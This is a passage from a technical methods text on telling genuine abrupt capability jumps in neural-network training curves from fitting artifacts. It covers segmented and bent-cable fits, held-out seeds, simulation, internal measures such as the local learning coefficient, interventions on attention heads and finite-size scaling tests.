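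Denser checkpoints have the same effect as more seeds, because the model treats every checkpoint as independent. Halving either the gap between checkpoints or the penalty adds about 15% more segments. On the fungal curves, switching to a Poisson prior added three or four breakpoints to each example. By a rough calculation, the switch halved the total penalty, so curvature alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Wandering noise, which the model leaves out, may explain some of it.

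False breakpoints are closest together where the curve bends most. With evenly spaced checkpoints, their density is proportional to |f″|^(2/5). For a loss of the form a + b/√t, the second derivative falls as t^(−5/2), so the density falls as 1/t and each breakpoint is at a roughly constant multiple of the previous one. Between steps 1,000 and 100,000, three breakpoints would fall near steps 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000. If the curve started at step 100 instead, they would move to about 600, 3,000 and 18,000. A breakpoint that shifts when the analyst trims the start of the curve is probably false.

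### Smooth curves to fit alongside the segmented line

To find out whether corners are needed, the analyst has to fit curves without them to the same scores. Some reasonable candidates are:

| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | a + b·t^(−c) | 3 |
| Logistic curve | L + (U − L)/(1 + exp(−(t − m)/s)) | 4 |
| Straight ramp between plateaus | L + (U − L)·min(1, max(0, (t − τ)/w)) | 4 |
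| Bent cable | a + b·t + d·q(t) | 5 |
| Smoothly broken power law, one break | a + b·t^(−c₀)·(1 + (t/B)^(1/r))^(−c₁r) | 6 |

The ramp is the segmented line for a jump between two flat plateaus, and the next part of this section defines q(t).

A plain power law is too weak a comparison for a curve with a plateau followed by a jump. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that the simplest power-law forms have no inflection point, whereas many measured curves start nearly flat and improve only later. A segmented line will fit such a curve better than a power law whether or not the curve has a corner. A logistic curve is a fairer comparison because it has a plateau at each end. It rises from 10% to 90% of its total gain in 4.4s steps, where s is its scale parameter.

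*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed the smoothly broken power law for plots of performance against model size, data, compute or training steps. On log-log axes, with the constant a subtracted, the curve has slope −c₀ well before the break at B and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. A larger r makes the change in slope more gradual. The middle 80% of the change happens while t grows by a factor of 81^r, which is 1.6 for r = 0.1 and 81 for r = 1.

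Caballero and colleagues apply terms such as "emergent" and "phase transition" to any curve with at least one break, however gradual, and nearly every curve in their paper has one. Finding a break with this family of curves is therefore not evidence of an abrupt change, and the analyst should look at r instead. They also acknowledge that the formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, a weakness it shares with the segmented line.

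*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a simpler "broken" form for language-model loss, the sum of two power laws plus a constant. If both terms are positive, the slope on logarithmic axes can only become shallower as training continues. The form suits a curve that flattens in two stages, but it can't describe a plateau followed by a sudden improvement.

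The comparison should include several smooth curves. Viering and Loog found no universal shape for plots of performance against training-set size, and they recommend trying several formulas and reporting how well the best one fits. All candidates must also be scored on the same scale. Caballero and colleagues minimise squared errors in log(score + 1), while the segmented fits described earlier use squared errors in the score itself, so each method is favoured when compared on its own scale.

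In the earlier worked example, where the score climbs from 0.02 to 0.90 over 2,000 steps, the closest logistic curve has s of about 380 steps and misses each corner by about 6 percentage points. With independent noise, a single run favours the ramp by about 8 nats on average, and ten seeds favour it by about 80. The shape of a jump is hardest to determine when the jump is very fast. If the climb lasted only 400 steps, a single run would favour the ramp by less than 2 nats.

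A smooth curve can still contain a jump. For example, a logistic curve with s = 50 has no corner but makes most of its gain in 220 steps. Whether a change counts as a jump depends on how much of the run it takes, and the analyst should choose the cutoff before fitting.

### The bent cable

The bent cable measures the width of a bend directly. It consists of two straight lines joined by a piece of a parabola:

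f(t) = a + b·t + d·q(t), where

- q(t) = 0 for t < τ − γ,
- q(t) = (t − τ + γ)²/(4γ) for τ − γ ≤ t ≤ τ + γ,
- q(t) = t − τ for t > τ + γ.

The bend is centred on τ and lasts 2γ steps. As γ shrinks to zero, q(t) becomes the ordinary hinge and the bend becomes a kink. A jump between two plateaus needs two such terms, one for each end of the rise.

The analyst can get an interval for γ in the same way as for a breakpoint's position, by refitting the curve at a range of fixed values of γ. If the interval includes bends narrower than the gap between checkpoints, the data cannot distinguish a kink from a bend, because at most one checkpoint would lie inside a bend that narrow. The upper end of the interval still limits how long the bend could be. For example, an interval for γ from 0 to 150 steps shows that the bend lasted no more than 300 steps, whatever its shape.

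Bends somewhat wider than the gap can be just as hard to detect. The cable is furthest from the kink at τ, where the two differ by only dγ/4. With R seeds, checkpoints Δ steps apart and independent noise, the average evidence against a kink is at most about

R·d²γ³/(80σ²Δ) nats.

The evidence grows with the cube of the bend's width, so doubling the width gives eight times the evidence. At the first corner of the worked example, ten seeds are enough to rule out a kink at the 95% level only if the bend lasts at least about 490 steps, or about two and a half checkpoint gaps. With a single run, the bend has to last about 1,050 steps, which is half the length of the climb.

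Reynolds and Chiu (2010), in *Understanding thermoregulatory transitions during haemorrhage by piecewise regression*, used the bent cable to estimate when rats' body temperature began to fall during blood loss. They took a reading every 15 seconds from 38 rats and could estimate a transition in 23. In 13 of those 23, the fitted γ was shorter than the interval between readings. In others the bend was gradual, with γ as high as 10 minutes.

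For the gradual transitions, the estimated time depended considerably on the model. In one rat, it was 23.3 minutes with the kinked line and 12.4 with the cable. Much of this difference probably arises because the two estimates mark different points. A kink fitted to a wide bend falls near the middle of the bend, whereas Reynolds and Chiu used the cable to find the temperature peak, which can come near the start. Similarly, if a training score leaves a plateau gradually, the first breakpoint may come well after the first improvement, so τ − γ is a better estimate of when the improvement began.

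The kinked line also gave narrower confidence intervals. Reynolds and Chiu attribute this to its stricter assumption and warn against reading it as greater precision. When the estimate of γ is zero, the usual formula gives no valid interval for the cable's transition time. Refitting the cable over a range of fixed values of γ avoids that formula.

Where possible, it is better to fit the cable to individual runs, because averaging runs can turn sharp kinks into a smooth bend. *A family of smooth piecewise-linear models with probabilistic interpretations* (Ferreira and Zocchi, 2020) shows that averaging sharp kinks whose times are spread evenly between τ − γ and τ + γ produces exactly a bent cable. If ten runs have kinks spread evenly over 1,000 steps, a cable fitted to their average will have γ of about 500, even though γ is zero in every run. Other distributions of kink times give slightly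 different bends. Ferreira and Zocchi compared three bend shapes on a classic set of measurements of flowing water and found all three plausible, so the exact shape of the bend probably matters little.

A hierarchical model can estimate the width for all runs together, but it may need separate classes for abrupt and gradual runs. Khan, Chiu and Dubin (2013), in *Therapeutic Hypothermia*, reanalysed the data from the 38 rats with a model that had both classes. They estimated that 39% of the rats had a gradual transition (95% interval 23% to 55%). They also simulated groups in which 90% of the individuals were gradual. A model that treated everyone as gradual underestimated the typical width, because the abrupt individuals pulled the average down.

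The mixture model also handles data with no clear transition poorly. Four rats showed a nearly straight decline, and the model put all four in the abrupt class. In a training study, the analyst should either give runs without a visible change their own class or remove them before estimating what share of the changes were abrupt.

### Scoring the rivals on held-out seeds

The fairest way to compare the candidate curves is by how well each predicts a run it was not fitted to. With ten seeds, the analyst fits each candidate to nine runs, scores its predictions at every checkpoint of the tenth, and repeats this until each seed has been left out once. Extra breakpoints that only fit noise in the nine runs will not improve predictions for the tenth.

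Holding out individual checkpoints is much less reliable, because deviations persist within a run. Suppose neighbouring deviations have a correlation of 0.9 and the analyst removes one checkpoint. A straight line between its two neighbours predicts the missing score with an error variance of

σ²·[1 + (1 + 0.9²)/2 − 2·0.9] = 0.105σ².

The true average curve has an error variance of σ², almost ten times as large. A curve that joined all the remaining points, with a breakpoint at each one, would therefore have a much smaller error than the true average curve. Viering and Loog also recommend splitting the points of a curve into fitting and test sets, but each point on their curves comes from a separately trained model. Burger and colleagues found that their smooth random-breakpoint model predicted HIV measurements better than the abrupt version, but they tested this on single measurements, not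 on whole patients.

Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by how well a fit to the earlier points of a run predicts the last few. This is reasonable for forecasting, which is their purpose, but it doesn't test whether the curve contains a jump. They note that points before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what follows it, and that a forecaster can discard them. A formula with too few breaks can therefore predict the last points best, even if the discarded part of the curve contained a jump.

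When the analyst compares two curves, most of the prediction error is noise that affects both equally. The analyst should therefore subtract one curve's squared error from the other's for each held-out seed and work with the differences. If one curve is correct and the other is off by δ on average (as a root mean square), the mean difference over T checkpoints and R seeds lies about

√(RT)·δ/(2σ)

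standard errors from zero. With ten seeds, 100 checkpoints, noise of 0.03 and a δ of half a percentage point, this is 2.6. The formula assumes independent noise and curves already known from other runs. Persistent noise usually makes the difference harder to detect, and three seeds will rarely settle a close comparison.

If every run has a sharp jump but the jump times vary across seeds, a gradual curve is the best single prediction for a new run, so it will predict better than a sharp jump even though no run is gradual. To account for this, the analyst can fit a distribution of jump times and a typical width to the training seeds. For the held-out seed, a program draws perhaps 1,000 jump times from that distribution, calculates the probability of the whole curve for each, and averages the probabilities. Doing this once with a sharp jump and once with a gradual one tests the shape of individual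 runs, because both versions allow for the same uncertainty about timing.

### Calibrating the method on simulated runs

Simulation shows how many breakpoints the method finds when the true curve is smooth. The analyst takes the smooth curve that best fit held-out seeds and generates artificial runs from it, with the same number of seeds and the same checkpoints as the real study. Each run needs its own plateau heights and timing, drawn from the spread in the real runs, and noise as strongly correlated across checkpoints as in those runs. The analyst then repeats the full analysis on every artificial set, including choosing the number of breakpoints.

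If the real runs gave four breakpoints and 30% of the smooth simulations gave four or more, the count is no evidence of a corner. An estimated false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points with 200 simulated sets and 0.7 percentage points with 1,000.

The largest gain that the fitted line makes within a small share of the run, such as 5%, is a better test for a jump than the number of breakpoints, since fits to smooth curves produce breakpoints too. The analyst calculates this gain for the real runs and for each set of runs simulated from a smooth curve, then checks whether the real value is larger than nearly all the simulated ones. Repeating the comparison with a second smooth curve is wise, because the result depends on how steep the first one was allowed to be.

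The same simulations can measure power, the chance of finding a jump that exists. The analyst adds a rise of known size and duration at a known step, reruns the analysis, and records how often it finds a steep segment in the right place. Repeating this for a range of sizes gives the smallest jump the study would usually detect.

A rough calculation shows what to expect. Take the smooth curve 1 − (1 − t)² with ten seeds, where the fit has four segments of 25 checkpoints, and add a step of size A in the middle of one segment. A straight line absorbs three quarters of the variance that the step creates. The remaining misfit is worth about

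250·A²/(32σ²) nats,

and the two extra breakpoints cost 30. At σ = 0.03 they break even when A is about 0.06. A jump of 6 percentage points would therefore have roughly even odds of detection, and the simulated threshold will probably be higher, since neighbouring breakpoints can shift to absorb part of the step. If such a study finds no jump, it has not ruled out one of 3 points.

### Segmented lines as summaries

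A segmented line can be useful even if the curve has no corners. Papastamoulis and colleagues describe their fit as a low-dimensional model of growth, in which a few times and slopes summarise hundreds of measurements. Fryzlewicz makes a similar case for fits with steps in level. An analyst can compare the dates of the changes with outside events, use the last segment to describe current behaviour, or use the whole fit as a starting point for a more detailed model.

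The first breakpoint helps predict when the next model will start to improve, whether the curve turns sharply there or bends over several hundred steps. The law that Aoyama and colleagues found for induction heads is an example.

Comparing breakpoints between models requires the same procedure for every model. If one model has 3 seeds and another has 96, the fit for the second will tend to have about twice as many segments, even if both models follow the same smooth curve. The analyst can fix the number of segments in advance, or draw equal numbers of seeds and use the same checkpoints and penalty for both.

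Too few segments can also make the breakpoint dates meaningless, as the one-breakpoint fit to the worked example showed. A published summary should therefore plot the fitted line over the average curve and state the largest gap between them. For the smooth curve with 96 seeds, five breakpoints describe the whole run to within a percentage point, and the report can give their dates as convenient boundaries for describing the curve.

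## Confirming a transition with evidence from outside the curve

A fit to the scores cannot show what happened inside the model, even when the breakpoint has a narrow interval, recurs in every seed and predicts held-out runs better than any smooth curve. To find out, an analyst can measure the model's internals, interfere with the suspected mechanism during training, repeat the analysis on runs that cannot learn the ability, and compare models of different sizes.

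### Changes inside the model

If a network starts to solve a task in a new way, something inside it should change at about the time of the jump, and this should hold in each run even though the jump's timing varies between runs. Researchers who already suspect a mechanism can measure it directly, as Aoyama and colleagues did for induction heads. Those who don't can measure the local learning coefficient (LLC), a local version of λ, the complexity term in the formula for Bayesian phase transitions.

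To estimate the LLC of a checkpoint with weights w*, a program takes a random walk through nearby weights and records the average loss along the way. It visits weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·ℓ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where ℓ is the loss, n is the number of training examples and β = 1/ln n. The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps the walk close to w*. The estimate is

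LLC = nβ·(average loss along the walk − loss at w*).

If the loss rises with the square of the distance in some direction, that direction adds ½ to the LLC (ignoring the effect of the second term). It adds ¼ if the loss rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the loss stays flat. A model whose loss rises quadratically in 100 directions and stays flat in the rest therefore has an LLC of 50, however many weights it has.

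In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then examined what the model had learned in each stage.

| Training steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
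| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

Between steps 6,500 and 8,500 the loss hardly changed, but the LLC fell while the first half of the induction head began to form. A segmented fit to the loss could easily miss this stage.

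The language model was trained with only one seed, so we don't know whether its boundaries would recur with others. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a much smaller transformer on regression problems with five seeds. The stages came in the same order in every run, at slightly different times. The theory behind the LLC assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is not generally true partway through training. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical reason for using plateaus is unclear, and they justify the method by its agreement with other measurements. That agreement is uneven. A second method, based on the path of the model's outputs through training, gave turning points at steps 7,000 and 17,700 in the language model, close to two of the boundaries. In one regression run it gave a turning point at step 168,900, where the nearest boundaries were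 at 126,000 and 320,000.

If no internal measure changes at a breakpoint, the jump may be an artifact of the metric, or the analyst may have measured the wrong thing. The opposite mistake, treating a coincidence as confirmation, is easier to make. A model with hundreds of attention heads provides hundreds of curves, and some will bend near any given step, so the analyst should choose the internal measure before looking at the breakpoints. Agreement between the score and the internal measure is also stronger evidence when the seeds jump at different steps. If every seed jumps at the same step, a change in the learning-rate schedule could have moved both.

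Internal measures work on a single large run if its developer saved checkpoints. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined one run of each of three public models with about a billion active parameters. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that attend strongly to the first token of a text rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring sampled checkpoints, at 117 billion and 264 billion tokens. In the other two models it rose gradually. The gap between the OLMo checkpoints means that its rise may have taken as much as 5% of the run. With one run per model, we also can't separate differences between models from differences between seeds.

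Xu found that the heads responsible for a skill can also change during training. Of all the heads that passed the induction test either when the ability formed or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. A single head's score can therefore fall while the ability remains, so it is safer to track the highest-scoring head at each checkpoint or the whole group.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss

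Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for jumps beneath the smooth total loss with a method called POLCA, which splits the loss by example and by direction of movement in the space of weights. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the loss on one example changes by approximately

Σ (g_b·m_b + ½·h_b·m_b²),

where the sum runs over a set of perpendicular directions b. For each direction, m_b is the distance the weights moved, g_b is the slope of the example's loss and h_b is its curvature. Adding up the terms for one direction over the whole run gives each example a separate curve for that direction. A clustering program then groups examples with similar curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the total loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints.

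They first trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but not by whether they needed a carry. Digits that needed a carry made up at most 51% of any cluster, compared with 97% with POLCA. After step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, 35.5% of the POLCA clusters had a breakthrough, compared with none of the clusters made from ordinary loss curves.

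The carry result is good evidence that the method can recover a real skill, because the researchers knew in advance which digits needed a carry. The 35.5% figure deserves less weight. They dated each breakthrough by the largest change of slope, which can be found in any curve, and counted a cluster if its average date fell after step 1,000 of a 10,000-step run. Curves of pure noise would usually pass this check, so it should also require a minimum size for the drop.

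In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the clusters often matched grammatical patterns. One cluster contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss changed abruptly along one direction, while the ordinary loss on the same words stayed smooth. A hidden breakthrough like this may not be a new ability, because a drop in loss along one direction can offset a rise along another and leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged.

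Finding nothing with POLCA doesn't prove that learning was gradual. Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that a direction chosen for its curvature may mix several concepts, which could hide a jump in one of them. For a single large run, the main obstacle is checkpoint spacing, because POLCA's approximation gets worse as the weights move further between checkpoints. The researchers recorded the arithmetic model every 20 steps, while Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. At that spacing, an analyst can still cluster the ordinary loss curves of individual examples, which needs no approximation but separated the skills less well than POLCA did.

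### Blocking the suspected mechanism

An internal change and a jump can coincide because something else caused both. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one, which tests whether the model uses a mechanism at that point in training. Researchers have to interfere with the mechanism during training to learn whether the jump depends on it.

Chen and colleagues did this with BERT, in which heads that track grammatical relations appear shortly before accuracy on a grammar test rises. They had reason to doubt that the heads mattered, because across seeds the strength of this attention pattern did not correlate with the model's abilities. They added a term to the training loss,

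λ·Σ (attention between grammatically linked words).

A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Attention between linked words | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

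With a permanent penalty, neither the attention pattern nor the grammar score showed a clear jump. The penalty also raised the loss, but damage to the model alone probably doesn't explain the missing jumps, because the rewarded runs had an even higher loss and a normal grammar score.

A brief penalty at the start of training made the jump in attention earlier and larger. Longer penalties delayed the jump and made it smaller, until no clear jump remained. Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between the grammar heads and an alternative strategy that the heads normally suppress. When the penalty was on, the loss had an early break at about step 6,000, which they attribute to the alternative strategy. Removing the penalty during that break produced the worst models.

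The experiment supports a limited causal role for the heads. Guessing gives a grammar score of 0.5, so even without the heads, the penalised models kept about 70% of the normal models' margin over guessing. The two groups' scores differ by 0.07, which is only about two standard errors. Runs with an equally strong penalty on attention between unrelated words would be a useful control. If those runs jumped just as late, the delay would have nothing to do with grammar.

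If a jump stays in place when its supposed mechanism is blocked, the mechanism was not necessary for it. That mechanism may still produce the jump in normal training, with another taking over when it is blocked. Measuring the model's internals in the blocked runs can help show whether this happened.

A developer with one large run can restart it from a checkpoint saved before the jump and train two branches, one with the penalty and one without. Each branch only needs to run a little past the original jump, so for induction heads it covers a small part of training. The branch without the penalty is necessary because a rerun may jump at a slightly different time by chance. These branches provide little evidence about runs with other seeds.

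### Runs that cannot learn the ability

Curves made from noise show how often a method finds breakpoints by chance. A real training run of a model that cannot learn the ability is a stricter test, because it shares the other runs' learning-rate schedule, instabilities and general improvement. If its score bends at the same step as theirs, the bend probably has nothing to do with the ability. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues served this purpose. Their loss curves had no bump, and the curves of small models with more layers first separated from them in the window when induction heads formed.

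Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used such blocked runs to test whether a change inside the model can predict a jump. He trained 30 two-layer transformers from different seeds, with all other settings fixed, on an artificial language in which stretches of text repeat. He dated each jump to the point where repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. The jumps occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

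The warning signal was attention to the previous token, the first half of an induction head. It crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before the jump, with a range of 825 to 1,125. The rank correlation between the step of the crossing and the step of the jump was 0.977. A threshold on the training loss predicted the order in which the seeds jumped equally well, but the loss crossed it only 50 steps before the jump, when the drop had practically begun. Howe used half of the seeds to set the width of the forecast interval, and the resulting 300-step interval contained the jump in all 15 of the other seeds.

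He also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on the same language without the repetition, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. In the ten runs without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061, below the threshold of 0.10. This was a weaker test than it appears, because the previous token was not useful to those models and they never formed the previous-token head.

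Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even when there is nothing to copy. The signal gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs on this language, between steps 650 and 4,400. A small early gain in copying was also unreliable alone, with two false alarms in ten runs. Howe had decided beforehand to test a rule that required both signals at the same evaluation, and this rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that could learn to copy, it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps and ranked the dates perfectly.

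If Howe had tested only the first language, the simple signal would have looked perfect. Even the combined rule has limited evidence. It raised no false alarms in ten runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 31%, and none in all 33 of his blocked runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 11%.

The 975-step lead held for 10 of 10 new runs with a different model width and 9 of 10 in a different language, but halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to the jump. Howe turned this into a rule that the jump comes between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, which held for all five runs at a learning rate he had not used before. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 gives a forecast of 5,550 to 6,800. We would expect a constant proportion if slower runs simply reached every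 milestone later, so the close correlation between the times of the alarm and the jump does not by itself prove that one causes the other.

Howe's seed experiments all concern copying in small models trained on synthetic languages. Most abilities that worry evaluators have no known precursor, and a signal found by searching may not hold up on new runs. For example, in his grokking experiments, a measure that needed no labelled data appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but then gave false alarms on new blocked runs.

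Developers of the largest models usually have one run and no blocked version of it. Public checkpoints have the same limitation. In five Pythia training runs, Howe found the previous-token head present at 1.07 billion tokens, while copying appeared only at the next checkpoint he examined, at about 2.1 billion. OLMo models also developed the head first. These results confirm the order, but they can't test a forecast for each seed, because copying appeared between the same two checkpoints in all five Pythia runs.

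A developer can still train small models on similar data with the same schedule and block the ability, either by removing the examples that teach it or by leaving out a part of the network it requires. Adding a control task to the tests of the large run takes less compute. For copying, the control could be a set of passages with the repetition removed. If the loss on those passages bends at the same step, the cause is more general than copying.

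### Whether the jump sharpens with scale

To describe the sharpening that the physicist's sense of a phase transition requires, Zhao writes the score near a transition as a function of

(x − x_c)·s^(1/ν),

where s is the size of the system, x is the quantity that drives the transition, x_c is its critical value and ν is a constant. The range of x over which the score rises is then proportional to s^(−1/ν). With ν = 2, a system 16 times larger has a transition a quarter as wide.

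For a jump during training, x is time, and larger models may take a different number of steps to reach the jump. The natural measure is therefore the relative width w/τ, the duration of the jump divided by the time at which it starts. Dividing by the length of the run instead can make a jump look sharper only because the run is longer. Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size on when induction heads form. If the jump also takes 2.5 billion tokens at every size, it fills 5% of a 50-billion-token run and 0.02% of a 15-trillion-token run, although w/τ is unchanged. A study that reports the jump's duration as a fraction of the run therefore needs to report w/τ as well.

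For a convincing test, an analyst would train perhaps ten seeds at each of four or more sizes, with the same data and the same continuous score, and fit the duration of the jump in each run separately. An average over seeds could sharpen with size merely because the jump's timing varies less between seeds in larger models. If w/τ falls as size to the power −¼, it drops from 1 to 0.35 over a 64-fold range of sizes. Several checkpoints must fall within the jump even in the largest model. The analyst should also compare a power law with a curve that levels off at a positive width, which would indicate a crossover rather than a phase transition in the strict sense.

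The closest measurement comes from Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo a prime p and used p as the system size. The driving quantity was the share of all possible sums in the training data. Their order parameter was the logarithm of the ratio of the variance of the model's internal representations along their five main directions to the variance along all the others. They measured it at the end of training, with 50 seeds for each condition.

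As p rose from 53 to 251, the order parameter climbed more steeply with the share of training data. A second test used the ratio

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets are averages over seeds. At a true transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at the same point. They crossed near a share of 0.39, and near 0.42 in a closer study with primes up to 397.

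The third test used the variance of the order parameter between seeds, which should peak at the transition, with a peak that keeps growing as p increases. A power law fitted the peaks better than a curve that levels off, by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, which is similar to BIC. If each of the six primes in the closer study contributed one peak, the levelling-off curve had about 16 times the squared error of the power law. But that curve can only flatten as p grows, so peaks that at first grew faster than p would favour the power law even if they levelled off later. Bi and colleagues describe this as a test against one simple alternative, and leave open whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

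They also listed the results that would have counted against a transition: curves that did not steepen, crossings that drifted with size, a variance that levelled off, or a crossing that disappeared on closer study. A claim about training time should include a similar list. Their own result does not resolve the question about training time, because they plotted it against the amount of data and kept the model the same size. They chose to vary task size because, they argued, changing a network's width or depth makes it a different kind of system.

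Three other studies partly address the question. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, by Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), reports abrupt transitions in a digit classifier as the penalty on large weights increases, but for one network size and not over training time. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) includes models of 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters with ten seeds per setting, but by its own account, its three values of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) are too few for a full scaling test. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) measures time as (epoch − g)/g, where g is the epoch at which a run groks. This axis is suitable for comparing sizes, but the paper's scaling result is for the size of bursts during training, which it calls avalanches, and not for the width of the jump.

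There is evidence against sharpening in the total loss. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on image data and chess games, giving larger models proportionately longer runs. They subtracted the estimated lowest possible loss and rescaled each curve so that both training compute and loss equal 1 at the end. The curves for all sizes then nearly coincided. Over much of the later part of training, when the learning rate was falling, curves for different sizes differed less than curves for different seeds of the same size. A segmented fit would therefore put breakpoints at about the same fractions of the run at every size. However, the total loss can stay smooth while individual abilities jump.

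None of these studies measures how w/τ for a specific ability changes with model size, so it is still unknown whether jumps in training sharpen in the strict sense. A single large run cannot answer this, but its developer could measure the trend in smaller models trained with the same recipe and check whether the large run follows it. Even if w/τ levels off as models grow, the jump may still mark a change in how the network solves the task, and the internal measurements and interventions can test for that change at a single model size.
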